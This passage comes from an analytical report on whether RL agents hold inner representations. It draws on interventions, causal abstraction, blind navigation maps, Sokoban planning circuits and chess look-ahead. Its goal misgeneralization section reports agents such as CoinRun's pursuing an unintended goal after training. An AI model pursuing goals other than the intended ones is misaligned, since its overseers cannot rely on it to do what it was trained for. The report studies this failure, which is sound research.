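The network now classifies both edited inputs as class A, but it does so for the first only because the edit activates unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who checked only the output would miss this and might think the experiment had found what makes the network recognise that class. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can appear harmless in one context and change the output in another.

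Unnatural states don't always invalidate a test. Halving the corridor agent's step gives h values such as 0.3 and 0.5, which never occur in the original agent, but this doesn't affect the test because the agent responds the same way to all values below 0.8. Setting h to 1.0 instead triggers the rule for pushing left, which ordinary runs never use. We would then learn about that rule, but not about how the agent normally finds its food.

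In a large network, we can't inspect the rule so easily. One remedy is to penalise edited states for being far from natural states with the same values of the relevant variables. Grant and colleagues did this with a language model, which made the edited states more natural without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that staying closer to natural states reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

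The Sokoban results hold up fairly well against this objection. Bush and colleagues found that very strong edits worked less well, which they attribute to activations leaving their normal range. An agent that was merely disrupted would also be unlikely to solve a whole puzzle by the intended route. A hidden pathway is still possible, and researchers could look for one by comparing the edited activations with those from levels where the agent takes a long route without any edits.

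### Backup pathways

An intervention can also fail to reveal a real dependence. For example, a corridor agent might have two identical position units and act on whichever value is larger. Setting one unit to zero or halving its step changes nothing, because the agent uses the other unit's larger value. We might conclude that neither unit matters, although the agent would lose track of its position if both were removed. Writing 0.8 into either unit in cell 2 would reveal the dependence, because the agent would eat there. So it helps to try more than one kind of intervention and to remove likely backups together.

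The maze network probably has backups of this sort. Putting real cheese on a square drew the network there more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, and Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The modest effects of their edits are therefore poor evidence that the network makes little use of the cheese's location. An intervention that has no effect shows only that the network can produce the same behaviour without that state.

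### Mappings that fit too easily

The most serious objection to causal abstraction is that almost any network implements almost any algorithm if we allow a complicated enough translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that for every output, each layer has a state that produces it. They also assume that the network solves the task and is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's structure. Under these assumptions, some translation always makes swaps in the network match swaps in the algorithm.

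The proof works because a layer preserves the whole input, so a sufficiently flexible translation can itself compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then select a state that makes the network produce that output.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models on naming the person who receives something in a short story. With flexible translations, models with random weights scored 100 per cent on the swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all. In the model they followed through training, linear translations came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. Restricting the translation to linear ones therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the network encodes its variables linearly, and some networks don't.

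The best reply is that the theorem proves only that a translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived translation, but they deny that this explains much. If a child really compares pairs by checking whether the objects in each pair match, we can predict how the child will do with new kinds of object (such as arrows pointing up or down), but a translation fitted to the old examples gives no such prediction.

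*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment that linear translations can mislead too. In a hypothetical language model, one unit records whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1) but affects nothing. Another direction in its activations controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). A translation can combine the two by using their sum and their difference as its axes.

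For "the man", the values are −1 and −1, which sum to −2. For "the woman", they are +1 and −1, which sum to 0. If we replace the man's sum with the woman's and keep the man's difference, which is 0, both values become 0. The verb value has moved halfway from singular to plural, although both subjects are singular. A linear translation that also tilts the axes can move it all the way to plural. Gender would then appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender for this purpose. Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

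These problems are worst when researchers choose a translation because it makes their interventions succeed. In the corridor test, by contrast, we obtain the translation, cell = 5h, from ordinary runs and keep it fixed, and we can then predict where the agent will eat after we halve the step. Bush and colleagues likewise fitted their probes to recordings of ordinary games, without using any intervention results. A probe's vector could still happen to overlap with an unrelated direction that steers the agent. But in the examples they show, the edits also changed the plan on unedited squares, and the new arrows led along the longer route.

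## Test whether the state works when its object is absent

An agent may act on an inner state only because the thing it supposedly represents keeps driving that state. Suppose another agent in the corridor has a unit, s, that is 1 when it smells food in its cell and 0 otherwise. It pushes right while s is 0 and eats when s is 1. Editing s changes its behaviour, just as editing h changes the corridor agent's. But we can explain each of its meals as a response to the smell, with s as one link in the causal chain. That explanation doesn't work for the corridor agent, because nothing in cell 4 sets h to 0.8.

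### Relays and stand-ins

For Gładziejewski, a representation guides action in place of something that can't guide it directly. If the agent can smell the food whenever it needs to, nothing has to stand in for the food, and s merely relays a signal. Gładziejewski doesn't rule out using a representation while its object is present, as when someone consults a street map while standing in the street. But the map could also guide them from elsewhere, for example when they compare routes they may never take.

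Shea agrees that the most obvious representations are those that work without immediate input from the environment, but argues that the same kind of explanation also fits simpler cases. An inner state can help a system perform its task function even while the feature it corresponds to is acting on that state.

Suppose an empty food wrapper in cell 2 sets s to 1. The agent tries to eat there and gets nothing. We can explain the failure by saying that s misrepresented whether food was there, even though the smell was acting on s throughout. But Shea also expects representations to interact in some internal process, and s feeds directly into a single action. Someone reaching for a cup in plain view is a better example for Shea. Their visual system combines several cues to estimate the cup's distance, and it would be odd if its states began to represent the cup only when the person closed their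 eyes.

A state that fails this test might still be a representation on Shea's account, and the safest claim is that it detects its object. Passing the test is valuable evidence of representation, because if behaviour fits an object that isn't currently affecting the agent, something inside the agent must account for the fit.

The corridor agent passes the weak version of the test but not the strong one, because h changes only when the agent moves. To pass the strong version, it would need something like a second unit, k, that copies h and then rises by 0.2 for each push the agent imagines. Starting from 0.2, k would reach 0.8 after three imagined pushes, and the agent could choose its whole route before leaving cell 1.

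### Agents that can't see the walls

The best evidence of weak decoupling in networks trained by reward comes from agents that navigate without sight. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023) put simulated agents into three-dimensional copies of real buildings and gave each a destination, such as a point five metres north and two metres west of its start. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. It sensed only its own motion, which gave it its position and heading relative to the start.

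The walls are a better choice of absent object than the agent's position, which is never absent because the sensor supplies it at every step. A wall affects the agent only by blocking a forward move, so once the agent has moved away, only its recurrent state can carry information about that wall.

The network had three recurrent layers of 512 units and no component designed to hold a map. An agent earned a reward of 2.5 for stopping within 20 centimetres of the destination. At every other step, its reward was the reduction in the remaining walking distance, minus 0.001. That distance accounted for the walls, but the agents received no reward during testing. They trained for about two billion steps in 483 buildings and were tested in 18 new ones.

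The agents reached 95.1 per cent of their destinations. Their paths scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, where the shortest path scores 100 and a failed trip scores 0. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues wrote a simple program that heads for the destination and follows any wall it hits. It scored only 46 per cent, even though they gave it the direction to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, succeeded about as often as the blind agents but scored 83 per cent for efficiency.

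Agents without memory almost never succeeded. When Wijmans and colleagues limited a trained agent to its most recent observations, its performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 observations, which covered 89 metres of travel on average. The agent hadn't trained with this limit, so the figure is only a rough guide to how far back its memory goes. But agents trained with a 256-step limit also performed worse than agents without one.

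A linear probe of the recurrent state could also classify with 98 per cent accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. The network presumably detected collisions from forward moves that took the agent less far than usual.

To find out whether the memory held the building's layout, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent finish a trip, then copied its final recurrent state into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent had the same sensor and network design, and had trained separately with memories of this kind. It scored 85 per cent for efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9. Some of that gain had other causes, including that the second agent attempted only trips that the first had completed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained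 network led along the same path. Both scored 13 points lower than agents given the first agent's memory.

The memory was just as useful for the return trip. It also let the second agent leave out detours. In a sample of 216 trips, 62 per cent contained at least one loop, and these loops averaged about eight metres. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the way back. These distances are small, but they show that the second agent crossed floor the first never had.

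Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the walkable area it shared with the true plan by the total area marked walkable in either plan. The average was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the plan sometimes included the opposite wall too. The drawing network must have supplied part of this from what it had learned about buildings in its own training.

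The memory is also selective. Networks trained to recover an agent's past positions made larger errors for positions on a detour, so the agents seem to forget excursions that didn't help them reach the destination. This would explain why the second agent didn't repeat those excursions.

The transfer experiment shows that the memory contains the layout in a form that a similar network can learn to use. It doesn't show that the first agent used the layout in the same way, because the second agent learned its own way of reading the memory. But the first agent needed a long memory to succeed and had no other source of information about walls it had left behind. Together, these results are good evidence for weak decoupling.

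Another experiment comes close to strong decoupling. Wijmans and colleagues switched off the second agent's motion sensor, leaving it only the copied memory and a record of its own last action. After training under these conditions, the agent could often complete trips of up to five metres. During these trips the network received no signal from the building, but the agent was still moving through the building, as the groove car is still on its track.

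The results for agents with depth cameras were inconclusive. On the measure used for the blind agents, floor plans from a trained agent's memory scored slightly worse than those from an untrained agent's memory (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but they scored better on a different measure. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, and Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when training offers no easier solution.

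### Planning inside a learned model

An agent passes the strong test most clearly if it can try out actions without taking them. Some programs do this by design. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games using three learned functions. One turns recent observations into an inner state. Another takes an inner state and an imagined action, and returns the next inner state and a predicted reward. The last takes an inner state and returns a value and a probability for each possible action. After k imagined actions, the estimated return is

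r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏvₖ

where the r terms are the predicted rewards and vₖ is the value of the last imagined state. A search procedure explores many sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, and then chooses a real action. The real game supplies only the starting state. The later states concern positions that don't exist yet, most of which never will, so MuZero's inner states are strongly decoupled from those positions.

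MuZero learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards and results of real play and with the recommendations of its own search. Its training doesn't require the internal states to resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it. These states might therefore only predict reward and not match the environment.

The corridor shows why this doesn't follow. Cells 3 and 5 both have a value of 0.9, because each is one push from the food, so a network that only had to output values could treat them as the same. A network that must predict the reward for any sequence of actions needs different inner states for them, because pushing right and then eating earns 1 from cell 3 but nothing from cell 5, where a wall blocks the push. The same is true of every other pair of cells. The state that follows an imagined push right from cell 3 must also lead to the same predictions as the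 state for cell 4. Accurate predictions therefore require the inner states to reproduce the layout of the corridor, but not the colour of its walls.

This holds only as far as the predictions are accurate. MuZero trains on sequences of actions it has played, so its inner states may not match the environment for actions it has never tried.

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model to generate imagined runs that train its policy. These runs are usually about 15 steps long and start from states the agent has really been in. In most versions, the model also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, so its inner states have to include details that don't affect reward. When Dreamer acts, it chooses directly from its current inner state without imagining anything. Its states are therefore strongly decoupled while it is learning, but an agent frozen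 after training no longer uses them that way.

In both programs, the designers built the planner that runs the model forward, and training determined only what the model outputs for each action. To find out whether reward can also produce a planner, we can study networks that don't have one built in.

### How a Sokoban network builds a route

The network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban is the best understood of these. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own version of it. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. A probe could predict over 90 per cent of its box pushes 50 steps ahead.

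The agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during loops than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with waits of the same length, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then took the same path for the next 30 steps or more. So the loops seem to give the network extra time to compute.

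In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the circuit behind this computation. They used the network from the earlier study, trained for two billion steps. Its recurrent state has 96 channels, each with one value for every square of the board, and 59 of these channels hold parts of a planned route. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

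Suppose a box has to travel several squares to the right to reach a target. The network first raises the values in a "right" channel near the box and near the target. Its weights then copy high values from each square to the next, extending the route forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts meet. Other weights start a turn by raising the value in a channel for a different direction. These weights are weaker, so the route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

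Negative values at walls and targets stop the route from going too far. If part of a route runs into a wall, the same weights that extended it carry the negative values back along it. This erases the last few moves and allows another route to replace it. When a square has two possible directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value remains. Separate channels then select the agent's next move, and after each move the new image of the board cancels the completed step.

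Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by intervening. In one level, the network had to abandon a route that ended at a wall. When they made the negative values there positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active. They found similar extension and suppression in four other networks they had trained independently.

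These weights encode how a push in each direction changes a box's position, which is part of what a world model needs, and the network applies them to squares that the box hasn't reached. The earlier study found no clear evidence that the network compares several plans. The later one shows that competing routes can exist side by side until the network settles on one. It usually settles on the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, not because the network calculates a penalty for each step.

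The network also relies on its stored plan while the board is in view. Resetting the 59 route channels, so that they kept nothing from earlier steps, reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. The network still received the board as input, so it could in principle have worked out the lost information again, but it didn't have time.

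### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with a search procedure, but the researchers used the network alone. The network received the current board and produced a probability for every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

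Reward shaped this network less directly than it shaped the Sokoban network. An earlier version of Leela played games against itself, using search to choose its moves, and this network learned by supervised training to reproduce the results of that search.

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The network has separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test this by replacing one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position.

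They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the right move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Replacing the activations for the square of the follow-up move, such as h4, at the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They made the same replacement for every other square except the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. The largest effect among these squares averaged only 0.55.

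They also traced how the information reaches the first move. The network has attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often passes it from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting the number that controls this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

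Other heads connect squares that a particular kind of piece could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads that matched the follow-up piece from passing on information from the square it would later occupy. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. The network seems to compute what the rook could do from h4 before the rook is there. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

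These puzzles were unusually tactical, so the results don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence of look-ahead to the player's third and fourth moves. The signal for the fourth was weak, and the effect's strength depended on which squares the moves shared. Cruz also found that in puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had evaluated both.

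Looking ahead to a winning move can influence the network's choice without guaranteeing that it plays that move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose at each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles where the move was right at a middle layer but wrong at the final one. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Most of the right moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. When the researchers changed its activations so that it put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

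### When the board is still in view

The chess network works all this out with the board as its input, but the object of one of its states can still be absent. If a state stands for the rook's present position, the board is acting on that state. If it stands for the rook's later move to h4, the object doesn't exist yet and so can't affect the state, though the state may help to bring the move about.

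Besides an object in the future, we need evidence that the network computes what would follow from a move before making it. When the smelling agent's s is 1, a meal usually follows, yet s involves no look-ahead. The chess heads and the Sokoban weights provide this evidence, since both deal with squares that a piece or box doesn't yet occupy. In the puzzles that the chess network fails, it also represents the follow-up to a move that it doesn't choose, so the state can't be merely a forecast of the network's own behaviour.

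If the object is a future or merely possible move, a chess network that computes several moves ahead in a single pass is using the state while its object is absent. This is true even though the network starts from the present board, because MuZero also starts from a real observation, as does a person studying a chess position. But the chess network has only 15 layers in which to look ahead, while MuZero can keep simulating further moves without new input.

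None of this shows that either network could work without seeing the board. To test the Sokoban network, researchers could show it a level for several steps, then blank out the image and see whether it finishes its plan. Success would be striking, but failure would be hard to interpret because the network has never trained on blank images and relies on each new image to cancel the moves it has completed. The test wouldn't work on the chess network, which keeps nothing from one position to the next.

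## Say what the state is about and when it is wrong

If one of the corridor agent's three pushes to the right fails to move it, the unit h still rises with every push. So h is 0.8 while the agent is in cell 3, and the agent eats where there is no food. This value is wrong if h stands for the agent's cell, since 0.8 corresponds to cell 4, but right if h stands for the number of pushes to the right, since the agent did push three times. Until we know what h stands for, we can't say whether a false representation caused the failure.

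A third possibility is that h stands for the distance to the food, (0.8 − h) / 0.2 cells. This gives three cells at the start and zero when h is 0.8. After the slip it still gives zero, although the food is one cell away, so h is wrong on this reading too. A slip therefore distinguishes the pushes reading from the place and distance readings, but we have to move the food to distinguish place from distance. The table shows whether each reading of h is true when the agent eats.

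| Change | Agent eats in | "In cell 4" | "Three pushes right" | "No distance left" | Gets food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cell 4 | True | True | True | Yes |
| One push slips | Cell 3 | False | True | False | No |
| Food moves to cell 3 | Cell 4 | True | True | False | No |
| Both | Cell 3 | False | True | True | Yes |

In every row, the agent eats as soon as h reaches 0.8, so its behaviour doesn't favour any of the readings. The distance reading is true exactly when the agent gets food, but this supports it only weakly, because eating works only where the food is. Any state that triggers eating would pass the same test if we took it to mean "the food is here".

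Retraining is more informative. Suppose a new agent receives a signal at the start that indicates which cell holds the food. Training could produce a unit that always starts at 0.2 and a threshold for eating that depends on the signal, in which case the unit tracks place. Or training could leave the threshold at 0.8 and make the unit's starting value depend on the signal, so that it starts at 0.4 when the food is in cell 3. The unit would then track distance to the food. The original agent's food was always in cell 4, so nothing in its training or wiring favours place over distance. It seems best to accept that h's content is indeterminate between the two, and to call it "place" only for convenience.

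### How theories settle content

Disputes like this are common in psychology. Shea mentions mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Researchers can agree about what makes these neurons fire and what effects the firing has, but still disagree about whether the neurons represent the other animal's goal or only a pattern of movement.

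In Shea's own theory, a state represents the condition that best explains how the system performs its task function. The explanation must be "unmediated", meaning that it doesn't rely on a further condition. The number of pushes fails this test because pushes affected the corridor agent's reward only by changing which cell it was in.

A state need not represent whatever causes it. Shea imagines that certain cells in a frog's eye respond to patches of light, and that the patches attract flies. The cells could still represent where the flies are, because the flies, not the light, make snapping worthwhile.

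The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a state describes the condition that explains how the consumer's response to the state led to survival and reproduction. If we put reward in place of survival, the corridor agent's rule for eating works only when food is in the cell, and its rule for pushing right works only when food is further along. The values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would then all mean "the food is further right".

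That content seems too coarse, because the differences between those values determine how many more times the agent will push. A defender of Millikan could reply that the step that adds 0.2 to h is also a consumer and needs the finer distinctions. Looking directly at what training selected also gives evidence against the reading that h represents pushes. On these approaches, then, h was wrong after the slip, though they may differ on how finely to describe the error.

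### States that describe and states that direct

Shea calls a representation's content descriptive if the representation is supposed to match how things are, and directive if it is supposed to bring something about. A state R has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps to explain, without mediation, how the system performs its task functions. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if the fact that C obtains when R is active helps to explain that performance in a way that doesn't depend on R's producing C. Without that last condition, a state that directs an animal to get sugar would also count as a report that the animal has sugar, because the direction usually works.

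A single state can both describe the world and direct action. Millikan calls such a state a pushmi-pullyu representation. For example, a motor command to raise the right arm directs the arm, but other parts of the motor system also use it as a sign that the arm is about to go up, and tense the leg muscles to keep the body balanced. Shea suggests that a rat's place cell might mean "I am here" when the senses activate it and "go here" when it serves as a target.

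The unit h probably has both descriptive and directive content too, because Shea attributes directive content to a state that feeds directly into behaviour. When h is 0.8, its descriptive content is that the agent is in cell 4, and its directive content is to eat. After the slip, the description is false, but the agent still carries out the direction. The planned routes in the Sokoban network are more directive than h, because planning a push is useful only before the push happens.

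Learned values are harder to classify. In the original corridor, the value of pushing right from cell 3 is 0.9 and the value of pushing left is about 0.73. Each number describes the return that would follow, and is wrong if the actual return differs. An agent that compares these values will push right, but neither value directs the push by itself, because the agent would push left if the value of pushing right were 0.5. The result of the comparison directs the agent, so the values are better classed as descriptions.

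In actor-critic methods, one output, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, nothing in the agent uses the critic's output, so by this report's standard it no longer represents anything for the agent, even if a researcher can still read it.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether description and direction can be separated so neatly. Standard reinforcement learning defines the possible states first and then adds a reward function that evaluates them. Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but if they also want coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a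 café. This is a good reason to expect an agent's inner states to leave out whatever doesn't matter to its goal, but a weaker reason to call those states directive, since a map that shows only cafés still describes where they are.

### Two training methods, two ways of grouping situations

The choice of training method can affect whether an agent's states group situations by value or by action. Suppose a corridor has five cells, with food in cell 3. Cells 2 and 4 are each one push from the food, but in opposite directions. Cell 1 is farther from the food than cell 2, but the best action in both is to push right. A network could solve the task equally well whether it responds alike to cells 2 and 4, grouping them by value, or to cells 1 and 2, grouping them by action.

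A mirror image is an example of a symmetry of the task, which is a relabelling g of its states and actions that leaves all the transitions and rewards unchanged:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks that had learned to reach a goal in a labyrinth with six successive two-way choices. The networks had the same layers and saw the same images. One learned by DQN, which estimates the value of each action and derives its policy from those estimates. The other learned by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and uses value estimates only to help make those adjustments. The researchers recorded each network's activations at every position and measured how similar they were between pairs of positions.

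In the DQN network, activations were similar for positions that were symmetric in the task, and much less similar for positions that only shared a best action. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4 per cent were symmetric and 30 per cent shared a best action. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared a best action were also symmetric.

DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from data collected by its current policy. To check whether this caused the difference in grouping, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network, on a smaller labyrinth, with a method that estimates values like DQN but collects data like PPO, and it grouped positions as DQN did. The results were less clear in two other tasks, balancing a pole and playing Pong, where the researchers had to use mirrored situations as a rough substitute for the full set of symmetries.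 Only DQN treated mirrored situations as more alike than random ones, but the effect in Pong was slight, and in the pole task both networks grouped situations by action.

Two agents can therefore behave equally well on the same task while their inner states distinguish different things, so we can't infer the content of those states from the task. Nor can we conclude that DQN's states describe the structure of the labyrinth while PPO's direct the agent's next move. Symmetric positions also have the same value, and Halvagal and colleagues note that in this labyrinth, grouping positions by symmetry or by value gives the same groups. DQN's states might therefore be only about expected reward. To find out, we could compare its states at positions that have the same value but aren't symmetric, in an environment that has such positions. We would also need interventions to check whether later layers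 use the similarity between states.

The grouping can vary even within one network. When Halvagal and colleagues described a small labyrinth in words to the language model Qwen2.5-72B, its activations grouped positions by best action whatever the wording. They clearly grouped positions by symmetry only when the prompt showed the labyrinth as a tree diagram.

### Agents that learn an unintended goal

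An agent sometimes acts competently in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

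The agent may have falsely represented the coin as being at the end, or it may have correctly represented the end and been heading there. The argument that ruled out pushes in the corridor seems to favour the first interpretation. Reaching the end earned a reward only because the coin was there, so the coin's location explains the agent's past success more directly. If a network state had guided the agent to the end for that reason, Shea's theory would give us grounds to say that the state represented the coin's location.

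Another experiment, in which Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, counts against this. An agent that took the coin to be beside the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The actual agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The best explanation is that its states contained an instruction to move right but no location for the coin. If so, the agent failed at its task function by following the wrong instruction, without misdescribing anything, because an instruction can't be false. The experiment didn't identify the states that guided the actor, so this explanation is inferred from behaviour in a situation that training never included.

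The critic made a more definite mistake. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images they didn't discernibly change with the presence of a coin. Training gave the critic the function of predicting reward, and reaching the end of a level without a coin brings none, so its high estimates there were false. The actor wasn't following these estimates, since they were highest just before the wall and the actor ran on through the wall.

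An agent can also go to the wrong place while at least one of its descriptions of the goal is accurate. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes ran to the corner where the cheese had always been, even though some of its channels correctly tracked where the cheese was now. The mistake was in which location it acted on. That choice was partly predictable from three distances in each maze, such as the straight-line distance from the agent's decision point to the cheese. A simple model using these distances was 82.4 per cent accurate at predicting whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

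We can tell these cases apart only in environments where the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment, or level, non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training can still accept a policy that pursues the unintended goal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

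The share of distinguishing levels may not need to be large in practice. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend having an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, since these will include distinguishing levels as long as the agent pursues the wrong goal. In their experiments this reduced the problem but did not always remove it. Such training should also make content more determinate, because it breaks the correlations that leave several contents equally good.

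An agent's most recent reward may not be enough to tell us what it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most were trained on one object and then another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them new, and fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents trained on a second object still favoured features of the first.

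Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape, although shape usually mattered more to these agents. We shouldn't assume we know which feature of a rewarded object an agent has learned to pursue.

### Failures that match a wrong map

If an agent's failures come from misrepresentation, its wrong actions should make sense given what it represents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The text showed the whole grid, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

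Arghal and colleagues took activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of one square to classify that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. They then applied the probe to every square to draw the whole map. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a linear probe only 39 per cent. The better probe found the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but it tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one.

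Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids to 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls. They conclude that inaccurate inner maps account for a substantial share of the model's failures.

This is the right kind of test, but the result is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on a slightly inaccurate decoded map by chance. The share of matches was highest where chance matches are most likely. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of grid. At every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid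 better than they fitted the decoded map, so the model evidently had better information than the probe recovered.

When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid did. This was partly inevitable, because more candidates make more moves count as optimal. A fairer comparison would use equally inaccurate maps with randomly placed errors. If the decoded errors predicted the model's mistakes better than the random errors did, the case for misrepresentation would be much stronger.

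Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. None of 456 such replacements changed the model's move, but replacing the activations in all the layers together did. The information that guides the move may be spread over many layers, though these results don't establish that the model acts on the map the probe decoded.

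### Whether the agent can detect its own errors

An observer can detect an error in an agent's representation even when the agent can't. Gładziejewski's account requires that agents be able to detect their own representational errors, but *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that this condition is unmotivated and too strong. The paper uses visual illusions as counterexamples. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even after we have measured them, and psychologists explain this by saying that the visual system misrepresents their lengths. If representing a length required the ability to detect mistakes about it, that explanation could be ruled out without testing it.

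Error detection still matters because, as *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* argues, if a mechanism can check whether its representations are consistent, their truth or falsity affects what it does next. The corridor agent has no way to make such a check.

A prediction error in training might seem to provide the check. Suppose a critic gives h = 0.8 a value of 1. The agent slips, eats in cell 3 and gets nothing, and h stays at 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is

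δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1

This error shows that things went worse than expected, but it doesn't identify h as the cause. It would be the same if someone had taken the food from cell 4. It also changes the weights but not h, so the agent is no better informed about its present position. A prediction error used only in training therefore detects errors in values, and it is part of the training process, so a frozen agent no longer has it.

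A frozen recurrent network can still correct itself within an episode, because its activations change even though its weights don't. The Sokoban network, for example, erases the end of a planned route that runs into a wall. This should count as error detection, since the erasure happens only when the plan conflicts with the board. But the network has detected that a plan won't work, which is different from detecting that a description is false.

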